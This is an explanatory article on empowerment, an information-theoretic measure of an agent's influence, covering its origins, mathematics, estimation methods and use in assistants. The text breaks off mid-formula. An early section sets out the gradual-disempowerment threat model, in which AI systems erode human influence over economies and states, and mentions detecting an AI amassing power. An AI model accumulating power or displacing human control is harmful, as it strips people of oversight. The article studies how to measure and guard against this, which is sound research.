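# Empowerment as a measure of human influence

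## What empowerment is and where it came from

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices could change what happens next. The agent may be a person, an animal or a robot. It has zero bits of empowerment if all its actions lead to the same result, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two results. Each doubling of the number of results it can reliably bring about adds another bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005), both as a drive for robots and as a hypothesis about how living things adapt. AI safety researchers have since taken it up because they want to know how much influence people keep as AI systems do more of the work of running a society. Some have also trained AI assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they serve.

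### Why people want a number

How much a person's choices change what happens depends heavily on the setting. Choosing what to cook settles most of the evening's meal, while casting one vote among millions has almost no effect on the result. This became a research problem because of concern about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of roles to AI, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gave the fullest account of it.

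"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also steer them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason weakens if the government is funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

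This can happen without anyone seizing power. A company hands decisions to software because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets an AI system draft its rules because the drafts come faster. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to keep in another, since economic power brings political power, which in turn shapes the economy. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version in which people stay rich, through capital income or state payments, while they direct less and less of what the economy does. This version makes a direct measure of influence attractive, because output and household income could both rise throughout the decline in human influence.

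So they ask for ways to detect and quantify the loss, though they concede that many social systems have no outside reference point. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) also argue, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that we need a way to measure power, both to notice an AI system amassing it and to track how much of it humans retain.

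Jedlička (2026) does not accept the forecast. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition, changes in public attitude and plain contrariness. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as predictions, but it doesn't weaken the case for a measure. It may even strengthen it, because if people do resist, they will want to know whether their resistance is working.

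### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Four ordinary words have fixed meanings in the mathematics. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment; for a lamp, the states are on and off. An *action* is something the agent can do at that moment, such as pressing a switch up or down. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so "when it gets dark, press up nine times out of ten" is part of a policy. The *horizon* is the number of time steps over which the effects of actions count. A person at a bus stop can change little in one minute besides where on the pavement they stand, but in an hour they could be anywhere in the city.

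The remaining ideas come from the theory of telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured the set by the logarithm of its size. He chose the logarithm partly for practical reasons. Adding one relay (a device with two stable positions) to a bank of relays doubles the number of positions the bank can take, which raises the base-2 logarithm of that number by one unit, called a bit. Shannon set aside what messages mean as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and empowerment, which builds on his theory, also leaves meaning out.

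*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the location of a visitor equally likely to be in any of four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits. A flip of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

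*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty that remains after it:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Let $Y$ be the roll of a fair die, which has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and let $X$ be the answer to "is it even?" Knowing $X$ leaves three equally likely numbers, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The answer therefore gives one bit of information about the roll, while the colour of the die would give none.

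A *channel* is anything that takes an input and returns an output with certain probabilities. Its *capacity* is the maximum mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Shannon gives the example of a teletype machine with 32 symbols, all of the same duration. Each symbol carries five bits, so a machine that sends $n$ symbols a second has a capacity of $5n$ bits a second. The capacity doesn't depend on what the operator types, or on whether the machine is in use at all.

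### The world as a noisy channel

Klyubin and colleagues applied this apparatus to an agent in its surroundings. The agent is the sender, and its signal is the action it takes. The world carries the signal, along with all the accidents and interference that the world contains, and what arrives at the other end is the later state. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

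Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the state that follows. $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits an observer of the later state would gain about which action the agent took. The agent picks each action with probability $p(a)$, and "max" means the largest value of $I(A;S')$ over every possible $p(a)$. The environment determines $p(s'\mid a)$, the probability of each later state after each action, and this stays fixed. For a horizon of $n$ steps, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ is the state at the end of it.

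Suppose a person is in a corridor with four doors, each opening onto a different room. The door they take determines which room they end up in, so $H(S'\mid A)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the room. That entropy is largest when the person picks each door a quarter of the time, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in any world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

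If all four doors instead lead to the same room, a simple count of the person's options would still be four. But the later state is the same whatever they do, so its entropy is zero and their empowerment is 0 bits.

The last case adds noise. A two-way switch turns a lamp on or off, but one time in ten it fails and leaves the lamp in the opposite state to the one chosen. If the person presses up half the time and down half the time, the lamp is on half the time, so its state has 1 bit of entropy. For a known press, the odds are still nine to one rather than certain, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, as with the bent coin. Empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, so a 10% fault rate removes nearly half of the influence. At a 50% fault rate, the lamp's state doesn't depend on the switch and empowerment is zero. At 100%, empowerment is back to 1 bit, because a switch that always does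 the reverse gives an observer as much information about the press as one that always works correctly.

Because of the maximization, empowerment does not depend on how a person actually uses their options. If the owner of the faulty switch presses up nine times in ten, the mutual information between their action and the lamp's state falls to about 0.21 bits, and if they only ever press up, it is zero. Their empowerment is 0.53 bits in both cases, because it is calculated using the $p(a)$ that gives the most mutual information. That $p(a)$ is not always uniform. Suppose a perfectly reliable switch also has a third button that turns the lamp on or off at random. Pressing all three options equally often yields 0.67 bits, while using only the two reliable options equally often yields 1 bit, so the maximizing $p(a)$ gives the random button no weight.

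Mutual information does not by itself show influence. It is symmetric, so a barometer carries as much information about tomorrow's rain as the rain carries about the barometer, yet moving the needle by hand does not cause rain. Empowerment avoids this mistake because $p(s'\mid a)$ must be the probability of a state when the agent *sets* the action, so that no common cause affects both. Salge and colleagues make this explicit by defining the channel through interventions, in the sense used in modern causal theory.

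In the founding definition, $S'$ was also the reading of the agent's own sensor, which is narrower than "the state of the world". Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the choice with a book. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives one result if only the page now showing counts, and two if the feel of the moving hand counts as well. They chose to count what the agent perceives. Under their definition, a neuron that someone triggers without ever noticing adds nothing to that person's control, even if a surgeon could watch it happen. Work on human influence often uses the state of the world as $S'$ instead, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do.

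### A drive that needs no goal

Empowerment began in work on adaptive systems, not as a theory of human power. Engineers who build these systems usually write a utility function, a score of how good each situation is, and they have to write a new one for every task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single score that would work for any body in any environment. They were also puzzled by how animals cope with situations that none of their ancestors met, since evolution works mainly through death, which gives a small population only sparse feedback. They suggested that organisms might have some general sense of which situations are good to be in.

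Their candidates for what such a sense would track are sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees, and money in a bank account. Each gives the organism that has it more things it could do next. Players of the board game Othello had already found that a position with more available moves tends to be better. Counting moves is crude, since several moves may lead to the same result and one move may have several possible outcomes. Channel capacity accounts for both.

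*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, tests the measure on an agent that can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring squares on an endless grid. The agent can reach 5 squares in one step, which gives it an empowerment of 2.32 bits, and 61 squares in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits. The paper then adds a box to the grid without changing the formula, which has no term for boxes. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent's sensor does not register the pushable box, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

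Their other test was a maze of ten squares by ten. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and it was high roughly where the average walk to the rest of the maze was short. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv moved on to a pole hinged to a cart, a standard exercise in control engineering. They instructed the system only to seek higher empowerment, instead of giving it the usual instruction to keep the pole upright. A 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues counts pole balancing among the problems that the measure handles successfully.

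These toy worlds support only a modest conclusion, that empowerment is often high in situations a person would also call good places to be. Salge and colleagues acknowledged that a bolder hypothesis, that evolution has produced organisms which behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, remained unproven. They also noted as a limitation that a robot that maximizes empowerment will not go where its designer wants if that place offers few options.

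Psychologists had worked on similar ideas for decades. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) names several forerunners. Rainer Oesterreich's principle of "efficiency divergence" (*Effizienzdivergenz*) holds that people should act so that their different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster urged people to act so as to increase the number of choices. Martin Seligman described learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow when actions make no difference.

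Seligman's case has the closest formal link to empowerment. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts the original experiments. One group of animals could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each animal in a second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, which ended only when its partner pressed the panel. The experimenters later put both groups in a box where an animal could stop the shock by jumping over a low hurdle. The first group learned to escape well, but the second group failed to learn. The experimenters defined control by comparing the probability of an outcome when the animal acts with its probability when the animal does not. If the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control. In the notation above, $p(s'\mid a)$ is then the same for all $a$, and the channel from action to outcome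 has zero capacity.

The psychological explanation of learned helplessness has since reversed. Baratta and colleagues now hold that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, and that an animal learns, when it can learn anything, that it *has* control. This reversal does not affect empowerment as a quantity, which describes the link between acts and outcomes and involves no theory of how a brain detects that link. But it counts against citing learned helplessness as proof that animals sense their own empowerment.

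### What an agent could do, whatever it wants

Because of the maximization, empowerment measures an agent's potential influence and ignores its habits. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A person who has taken the same door every morning for thirty years has 2 bits of empowerment in the four-door corridor, the same as a newcomer who tries a different one each day. For a measure of human influence this is partly a strength, since a right that someone never exercises is still a right. But it also calls for care, because the formula counts every option the world would respond to, including options the person has never heard of or could not work out how to use.

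Empowerment also leaves out what the agent wants. The researchers intended this, because a score that works for any creature cannot presuppose the creature's goals. They give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not flashing in the dark is useful.

Empowerment takes no account of goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe, and this matters more when the agent is a person. Suppose a corridor has two doors, one to a pharmacy and one to a broom cupboard, and somebody walls up the pharmacy and adds three more cupboards. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2, but someone who came for medicine is worse off. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejected empowerment on related grounds when he needed to measure what people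 lose to an AI adviser. He wanted a quantity he could subtract to get the gap between what a person could once have attained and what they actually attain, judged by their original preferences. A difference in channel capacity does not give that gap.

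## How empowerment is defined precisely and computed

The formula for empowerment, $\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$, leaves open what to include in $A$ and $S'$. Two researchers can correctly get different figures for the same person in the same room if one looks a minute ahead and the other an hour, or if only one lets the person react to events. Even after they agree on a definition, they can only estimate empowerment outside small environments.

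### Horizon, outcome and sensor

A horizon can be too short or too long to be informative. Salge and colleagues illustrate both problems with the ten-by-ten maze from the founding work. At a horizon of one step, only the walls right beside the agent matter, so an agent in a small room can get the same score as one in an open field. At 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. This is the highest value possible in the maze, but it can't be used to distinguish good positions from bad ones.

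A longer horizon can also lower empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of a noisy world with two actions and three states, one of them a trap where nothing the agent does makes any difference. From one of the other states, empowerment is 0.77 bits at one step, 1.12 at two and 1.01 at five. It can fall because only the state at the horizon counts, and the effect of an early action can vanish before then.

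*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random one. At each step, the count stops with a small, constant probability, and the state where it stops is the one used to compute empowerment. If that probability is 5%, this state is 19 steps ahead on average. Nearer states get more weight than distant ones.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count only the final state as the outcome or the whole path to it. On the endless grid of the founding experiments, an agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. It can take $5^5 = 3125$ different paths, and if each path counts as a separate outcome, its empowerment is 11.61 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path. Their figure can't exceed $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. On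 the open grid it equals this maximum at every square, so it depends only on the number of steps and actions, not on the agent's surroundings.

Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's final sensor reading includes every action it has taken, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading. Most applications avoid this by counting only part of the state. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, a matrix selects the components that an agent is trying to control, such as its position but not its speed.

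Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Suppose that in half the rooms of a hotel, pressing the light switch up turns the lamp on, and in the other half it turns the lamp off. A guest who knows which kind of room they are in has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. A guest who doesn't know and gets only one press has none, because pressing up or down turns the lamp on half the time. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the current state never lowers average empowerment and often raises it.

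### Actions fixed in advance or adapted on the way

The original formula assumes open-loop control, in which the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out regardless of what happens along the way. Under closed-loop control, each action may depend on what has happened so far.

Suppose a person with two keys is in front of a locked door. Each key is equally likely to be the right one, and after the first step a sign shows which it is. At the second step the person tries one key or leaves the door alone. Let $S'$ be only whether the door is open at the end.

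If the person must decide beforehand, trying a key opens the door half the time and leaving it alone never does. Let $u$ be the probability that they try a key. The door then ends open with probability $u/2$, and every attempt leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the result, so

$$I(A;S') = H(u/2) - u,$$

where $H(u/2)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $u/2$. This is largest at $u = 2/5$, where it equals $0.72 - 0.40 = 0.32$ bits. If the person may look at the sign first, they can open the door for certain or leave it shut for certain, and capacity is 1 bit.

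The difference depends on defining $S'$ narrowly. If $S'$ also included the sign, a person who chooses a key at random beforehand would score 1 bit too, because the sign and the door together reveal which key they tried. When the sign is for key A, an open door shows that the person tried A, and a shut door shows that they tried B. The person still cannot control whether the door opens, so including more in $S'$ can hide the loss of control that a researcher wants to find.

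Closed-loop control also complicates the mathematics. People open their umbrellas when it rains, so their actions carry a good deal of information about the weather without affecting it. Ordinary mutual information would count this as influence. Directed information, a form of mutual information for sequences in which each action may respond to what has already happened, leaves it out:

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\,S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}).$$

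$A_{1:t}$ stands for the actions up to step $t$, and $S_{0:t-1}$ for the states before step $t$. Each term is the information that the actions give about the new state beyond what the earlier states gave. In the example of the umbrella and the weather, this information is zero.

Capdepuy introduced directed information into the definition of empowerment in 2011. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) adopts this version and lets the researcher choose which stretch of actions and which stretch of observations to count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maximize directed information over every way a person could respond to the history so far. The resulting value is never lower than the open-loop or final-state value for the same situation, and they call it the most generous choice.

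Another approach, used in the door calculation, treats a whole plan ("use the key on the sign") as a single input and measures how much the final state reveals about the plan. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, call such plans options and built a world to show how badly open-loop empowerment can fail. A safe corridor leads to an open square tiled like a chessboard. On one colour of tile only left and right work, on the other only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that doesn't observe the tiles soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square is low and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximizes it stays in the corridor. With closed-loop options, the agent learned to reach different parts of the square.

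Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed a third closed-loop measure. Process empowerment is

$$\max_{\pi} I(S_{T+1};\,S_{1:T},A_{0:T} \mid s_0),$$

where $\pi$ is a set of policies that may respond to everything seen since the starting state $s_0$. Their main test is a grid with a narrow bridge over water, where wind sometimes blows the agent off course and falling in is fatal. Open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge, and an agent that follows it stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily towards the far side, where there is more room to move. Without wind, the two measures agree exactly.

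Process empowerment differs from directed information because it puts the intermediate states $S_{1:T}$ on the same side of the formula as the actions, so it also counts chance events. Suppose the person at the door has only key A and has to use it. The door opens whenever the sign shows A, so the sign and the action together determine the result, and process empowerment is 1 bit. Directed information is zero because the person had no choice to make. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes this noise and explain how to remove it, but they keep it because their algorithm needs that form. The gap between the two measures on the windy bridge therefore comes partly from the value of being able to react and partly from the wind itself.

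In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop measures to make little difference in most scenarios. The chessboard and bridge examples don't refute this, because they were designed to show the difference. But a person who spends the day reacting to other people's decisions is more like the robot on the bridge than a robot in an unchanging maze, so an open-loop measure will probably understate human influence.

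### How other people enter the channel

Empowerment belongs to one agent at a time, and everyone else is part of that agent's surroundings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the formula for a human $h$ and a robot $r$ who act at the same moment:

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s_{t-1})\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_h, a_r).$$

The robot's policy $\pi_r$ gives the probability of each robot action. The sum averages over these actions, which leaves a channel from the human's action to the next state.

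In this calculation, another person's behaviour has the same effect as a mechanical fault. Suppose two housemates share a lamp, and the second reverses the first's choice at random one time in ten. The first housemate's empowerment over the lamp is then 0.53 bits, as with the faulty switch. If the second announces each evening whether a reversal is coming, the first can allow for it, and their empowerment returns to 1 bit. A person's empowerment therefore depends on what we assume about how everybody else behaves, and it can change when their behaviour does, even if the lamp and the switch stay the same.

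### What a person could do and what they do

All of these variants keep the maximization, so they measure what a person could do. Effective empowerment drops the maximization and measures the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the person actually follows. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Capdepuy, who called the quantity "actualized" empowerment, and they illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who seeks capacity, the maximized quantity, climbs to the summit, where every trail is open, while one who seeks effective empowerment walks down by a different trail each time.

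A person who always acts the same way in a given state has zero effective empowerment there, however much they could change by acting differently. For example, whether to brake at a red light may be the most consequential choice of a trip, but if a driver always brakes, the car's position a moment later gives no new information about that choice. A driver who decided by tossing a coin would have much higher effective empowerment. A low value can therefore mean either that a person has no options or that they always choose the same one.

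Effective empowerment also depends on whose behaviour the researcher pools. Suppose half the commuters at a junction always turn left and the other half always turn right. Each commuter alone has zero effective empowerment there, but if the researcher pools them as though they were one person, they have 1 bit.

Effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the person's own actions, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this upper bound as an estimate. It also cannot exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over possible ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour. Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate than capacity because it requires only records of what people did and what followed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) therefore both use it for work on AI assistants.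 Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes capacity at scale in worlds with many continuous variables. In papers on assistants, "empowerment" usually means effective empowerment.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Computing capacity requires a search over all possible $p(a)$. The standard method is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It requires the probability of every result of every action, and it repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

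Jung and colleagues describe a case that shows why the search is necessary. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. Jung and colleagues measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

1. Give every action the same weight, 0.01. State 1 then has a probability of 0.99 and state 2 a probability of 0.01.
2. For each action $a$, calculate how far its results differ from the average result: $d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$. For each of the 99 ordinary actions this is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. For the odd one it is $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.61. The weighted average of these values is the mutual information, about 0.056 nats.
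3. Multiply each weight by $e^{d_a}$. The ordinary actions go from 0.01 to 0.0101 each, which adds up to 1. The odd action goes from 0.01 to 1.
4. Divide by the total, which is 2, so that the weights again sum to one. The odd action now has half the weight, and the other 99 share the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2. Every $d_a$ is now $\ln 2$, so the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, and another update changes nothing.

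The empowerment is 1 bit, as it should be for an agent that can choose between two results. If all 100 actions had been weighted equally, the figure would have been close to zero, because 99 of them lead to the same result.

In a world without noise, one update is enough, because it makes all the reachable results equally likely. With noise, more updates are needed, and the user stops when the estimate barely changes. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, but the error is at most the gap between the weighted average of the $d_a$ and the largest $d_a$, because the true capacity always lies between these two values. In the example, they were 0.056 and 4.61 at the start, and both were 0.69 after one update. Every action must start with a weight above zero, because each update multiplies the weights and a weight of zero would stay zero.

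The problem with equal weights gets worse at longer horizons. In the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, one state lets the agent choose reliably between two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon from one step to five. With equal weights on all action sequences, the figure falls to 0.19 bits at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap.

The algorithm gives useful maps of empowerment in small worlds. Jung and colleagues applied it to a standard exercise in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The exercise has 500 states and six actions, so there are 216 possible three-step sequences. Empowerment ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, or near the destination once the passenger was on board, although nobody had programmed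 in the goal of carrying passengers.

### Too many sequences to list

The taxi's 216 sequences are manageable, but 10 actions over 10 steps give $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, and an eleventh step makes it 100 billion. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds that the calculation for one state can't be reused for the next, so the search must be repeated for every state. In the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use for continuous worlds, the amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of sequences, because the algorithm compares the results of each sequence with those of all the others. Ten billion sequences would require $10^{20}$ comparisons per round, before any repetition to average out chance.

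There are even more closed-loop plans, because each one must specify an action for every series of signals the agent might see. If the agent sees one of two signals after each step, a 10-step plan contains 1023 separate decisions, and with 10 actions there are $10^{1023}$ plans. Algorithms such as the one for process empowerment avoid listing the plans by storing a probability for each action after each possible history and updating one time step while holding the others fixed, but the number of histories also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

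One solution is to drop most of the action sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps the few short sequences that contribute most, extends each by a few steps, and selects again. Removing options can't raise an agent's channel capacity, so any error from dropping sequences makes the empowerment estimate too low.

### Estimates from samples

Continuous quantities such as position and speed can make empowerment infinite. If a person could set a dial to any real number and there were no noise, they could store unlimited information in its position. Real dials have noise but simulated ones don't, so researchers who work with simulations have to add it, and the empowerment they compute depends on how much they add.

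The crudest remedy is to divide the continuum into bins. Salge and colleagues show that this can make equivalent positions appear to differ in empowerment. Suppose a researcher rounds every position to the nearest whole number, and an agent can move 0.2 in either direction. The agent has two distinguishable outcomes at 1.5 but only one at 1.0, although the two positions are otherwise alike.

Jung and colleagues avoided bins by drawing random outcomes of each action from a model of the world and averaging over them. For fixed weights, this estimate is neither too high nor too low on average. Maximizing over the weights tends to push it up, because the search favours weights that happen to look good in that sample. They also had to learn the model from experience. To predict several steps ahead, they fed its average prediction for one step into the next, which understates how uncertain the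 future is and so makes the agent look more influential. They judged this error negligible over the three to five steps they used.

Simple counting is more clearly biased, because it overestimates empowerment when there are too few observations per action. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a counting estimator for effective empowerment, as a check on another method. It divides the number of times an action led to a state by the number of times someone took the action. Suppose 100 buttons are connected to nothing, and a lamp next to them flickers at random. Someone presses each button once and writes down whether the lamp was on. Every button then has exactly one recorded result, about half of them "on" and half "off", so the estimate is near 1 bit, although the true value is zero. More presses per button would lower the estimate. The bias is a serious problem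 for social data, where most situations never recur exactly.

### A lower bound from guessing the action

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without both the list of sequences and the model of the world. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They trained a neural network to guess the action from the situation before and after it. If $q(a\mid s,s')$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$, then

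$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over actual experience. No guesser can do better on average than one that knows the true probabilities, so the right-hand side never exceeds the left. The two sides are equal if the network has learned those probabilities exactly.

In the corridor with four doors, a person who picks each door equally often has 2 bits of empowerment, no matter how well a network can identify the door from the room. A network that always identifies the door scores $2 + \log_2 1 = 2$ bits. One that gives the correct door a probability of 70% scores $2 + \log_2 0.7$, or 1.49 bits. One that has learned nothing gives each door 25% and scores zero.

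The estimate errs low for two reasons, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as a chain of inequalities. The bound lies below the effective empowerment of the current policy, by a gap that closes as the guesses improve. Effective empowerment lies below capacity, by a gap that closes as the policy approaches the best $p(a)$. Mohamed and Rezende try to narrow both gaps by alternately improving the guesser and the choice of actions. Guessing the action tends to be easier than predicting the next state. On a grid, for example, only one action explains a move between two neighbouring squares, while several squares may come next.

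The lower-bound guarantee holds only for an average over fresh cases, so a network scored on the cases it learned from may give too high an estimate. In Mohamed and Rezende's method, a further network approximates the final empowerment figure, which may then be too high or too low. Comparisons are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to detect a loss of influence, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the true difference. If the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1.5, the person may have lost options, or the network may be worse at guessing in the new situation.

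Gregor and colleagues apply the same bound to closed-loop options. In one test, they gave an agent 30 options on a grid where it was pushed in a random direction after one step in five, on average. They rewarded it when a network could identify from its final square which option it had followed. The options spread out until each led to its own small area. Gregor and colleagues consider it an advantage that the resulting figure covers only what the agent has learned to do, since an option it can't learn to use is worth nothing to it. That argument works when the network and the agent learn together, but when the network is estimating a human's influence, its failure to learn an option doesn't mean that the human can't use it.

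Ji and colleagues credit bounds of this type and contrastive estimators with making empowerment effective in tasks with camera images. Contrastive estimators are trained to distinguish real pairs of action and outcome from mismatched ones. Some projects use a rougher proxy, such as the variance of the states a person can reach.

### The linear-Gaussian method

The fastest method assumes that results are proportional to actions, at least for small ones. The later state is then

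$$S' = TA + Z,$$

where $T$ is a matrix that turns actions into results, and $Z$ is noise that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Since a large enough push would overcome any amount of noise, the method also needs a limit on power, meaning the average squared size of the action.

A standard operation on matrices, the singular value decomposition, splits this system into separate channels that do not interfere with each other. If channel $i$ multiplies its input by $\sigma_i$, receives power $P_i$ and has noise with a variance of 1, the total capacity is

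$$C = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2 P_i\right).$$

The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling. It gives power to the strongest channel until a little more would add just as much capacity in the next strongest, then splits the remaining power between them.

Suppose a push moves a cart twice as far forwards as sideways, so that $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$. A power budget of 0.75 goes entirely to the forward direction and gives 1 bit. With a budget of 2.75, the forward direction receives 1.75 and the sideways direction 1, which gives $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ bits. The decomposition takes the most computation, but it is quick enough for a robot to repeat while it moves.

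Researchers still use this method. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates how small actions by an otherwise passive agent would change the later state, then adds sensor noise and applies water-filling. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) instead makes the approximation around a planned course of action. The channel then depends on the plan, so the controller can search for plans that increase the channel's capacity as it acts.

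The method can overestimate or underestimate empowerment. It overestimates for a cart next to a wall, because its linear model lets the cart roll through the wall. It underestimates when there is a box to push just beyond the range of small movements, because the local response doesn't reflect the box. It also underestimates when the noise has the assumed variance but isn't Gaussian, because Gaussian noise reduces empowerment more than any other noise with the same variance. Motors have a hard limit on each push, but the formula limits only the average power. Setting that average to the square of the hard limit allows every push the motor can make and some it can't, so the result is too high.

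The power limit can change which of two situations has higher empowerment. For example, one position might have a single strong control ($\sigma^2 = 4$) and another two moderate ones ($\sigma^2 = 2$ each). At a power of 1, the position with the strong control has higher empowerment (1.16 bits against 1.00), but at a power of 8, the position with two moderate controls does (3.17 bits against 2.52). Salge and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it upright, but with a strong motor and a suitable time step, it left the pendulum hanging because the motor could already move it anywhere from there.

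## Robots and game agents trained to raise a person's empowerment

A robot that maximizes its own empowerment keeps its options open. Designers turn it into an assistant by having it maximize a person's empowerment instead. The robot still chooses its own actions, but it now tries to improve the channel from the person's actions to what the person experiences afterwards. It can improve this channel by holding a door open for the person, or worsen it by standing in the doorway.

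The advantage of raising a person's empowerment is that the robot doesn't have to know what the person wants. Most assistants infer a goal from the person's behaviour and then help with it. This goes wrong if the person acts in a way the robot's model doesn't allow for, or if their real goal isn't among the ones the robot considers. An assistant that raises empowerment doesn't need a list of goals, but it does need a model of what the person can do and how the world responds, which is hard to get.

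### Game companions and the laws of robotics

Computer games were an early test of the idea. Many games give the player a companion, a character that the computer controls, and programmers usually write out its behaviour in advance. The script tends to fail in situations that they didn't foresee. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, replaced the script with a single rule. At every turn, the companion takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

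$$0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_P\mid a] + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_C\mid a] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_{C\to P}\mid a].$$

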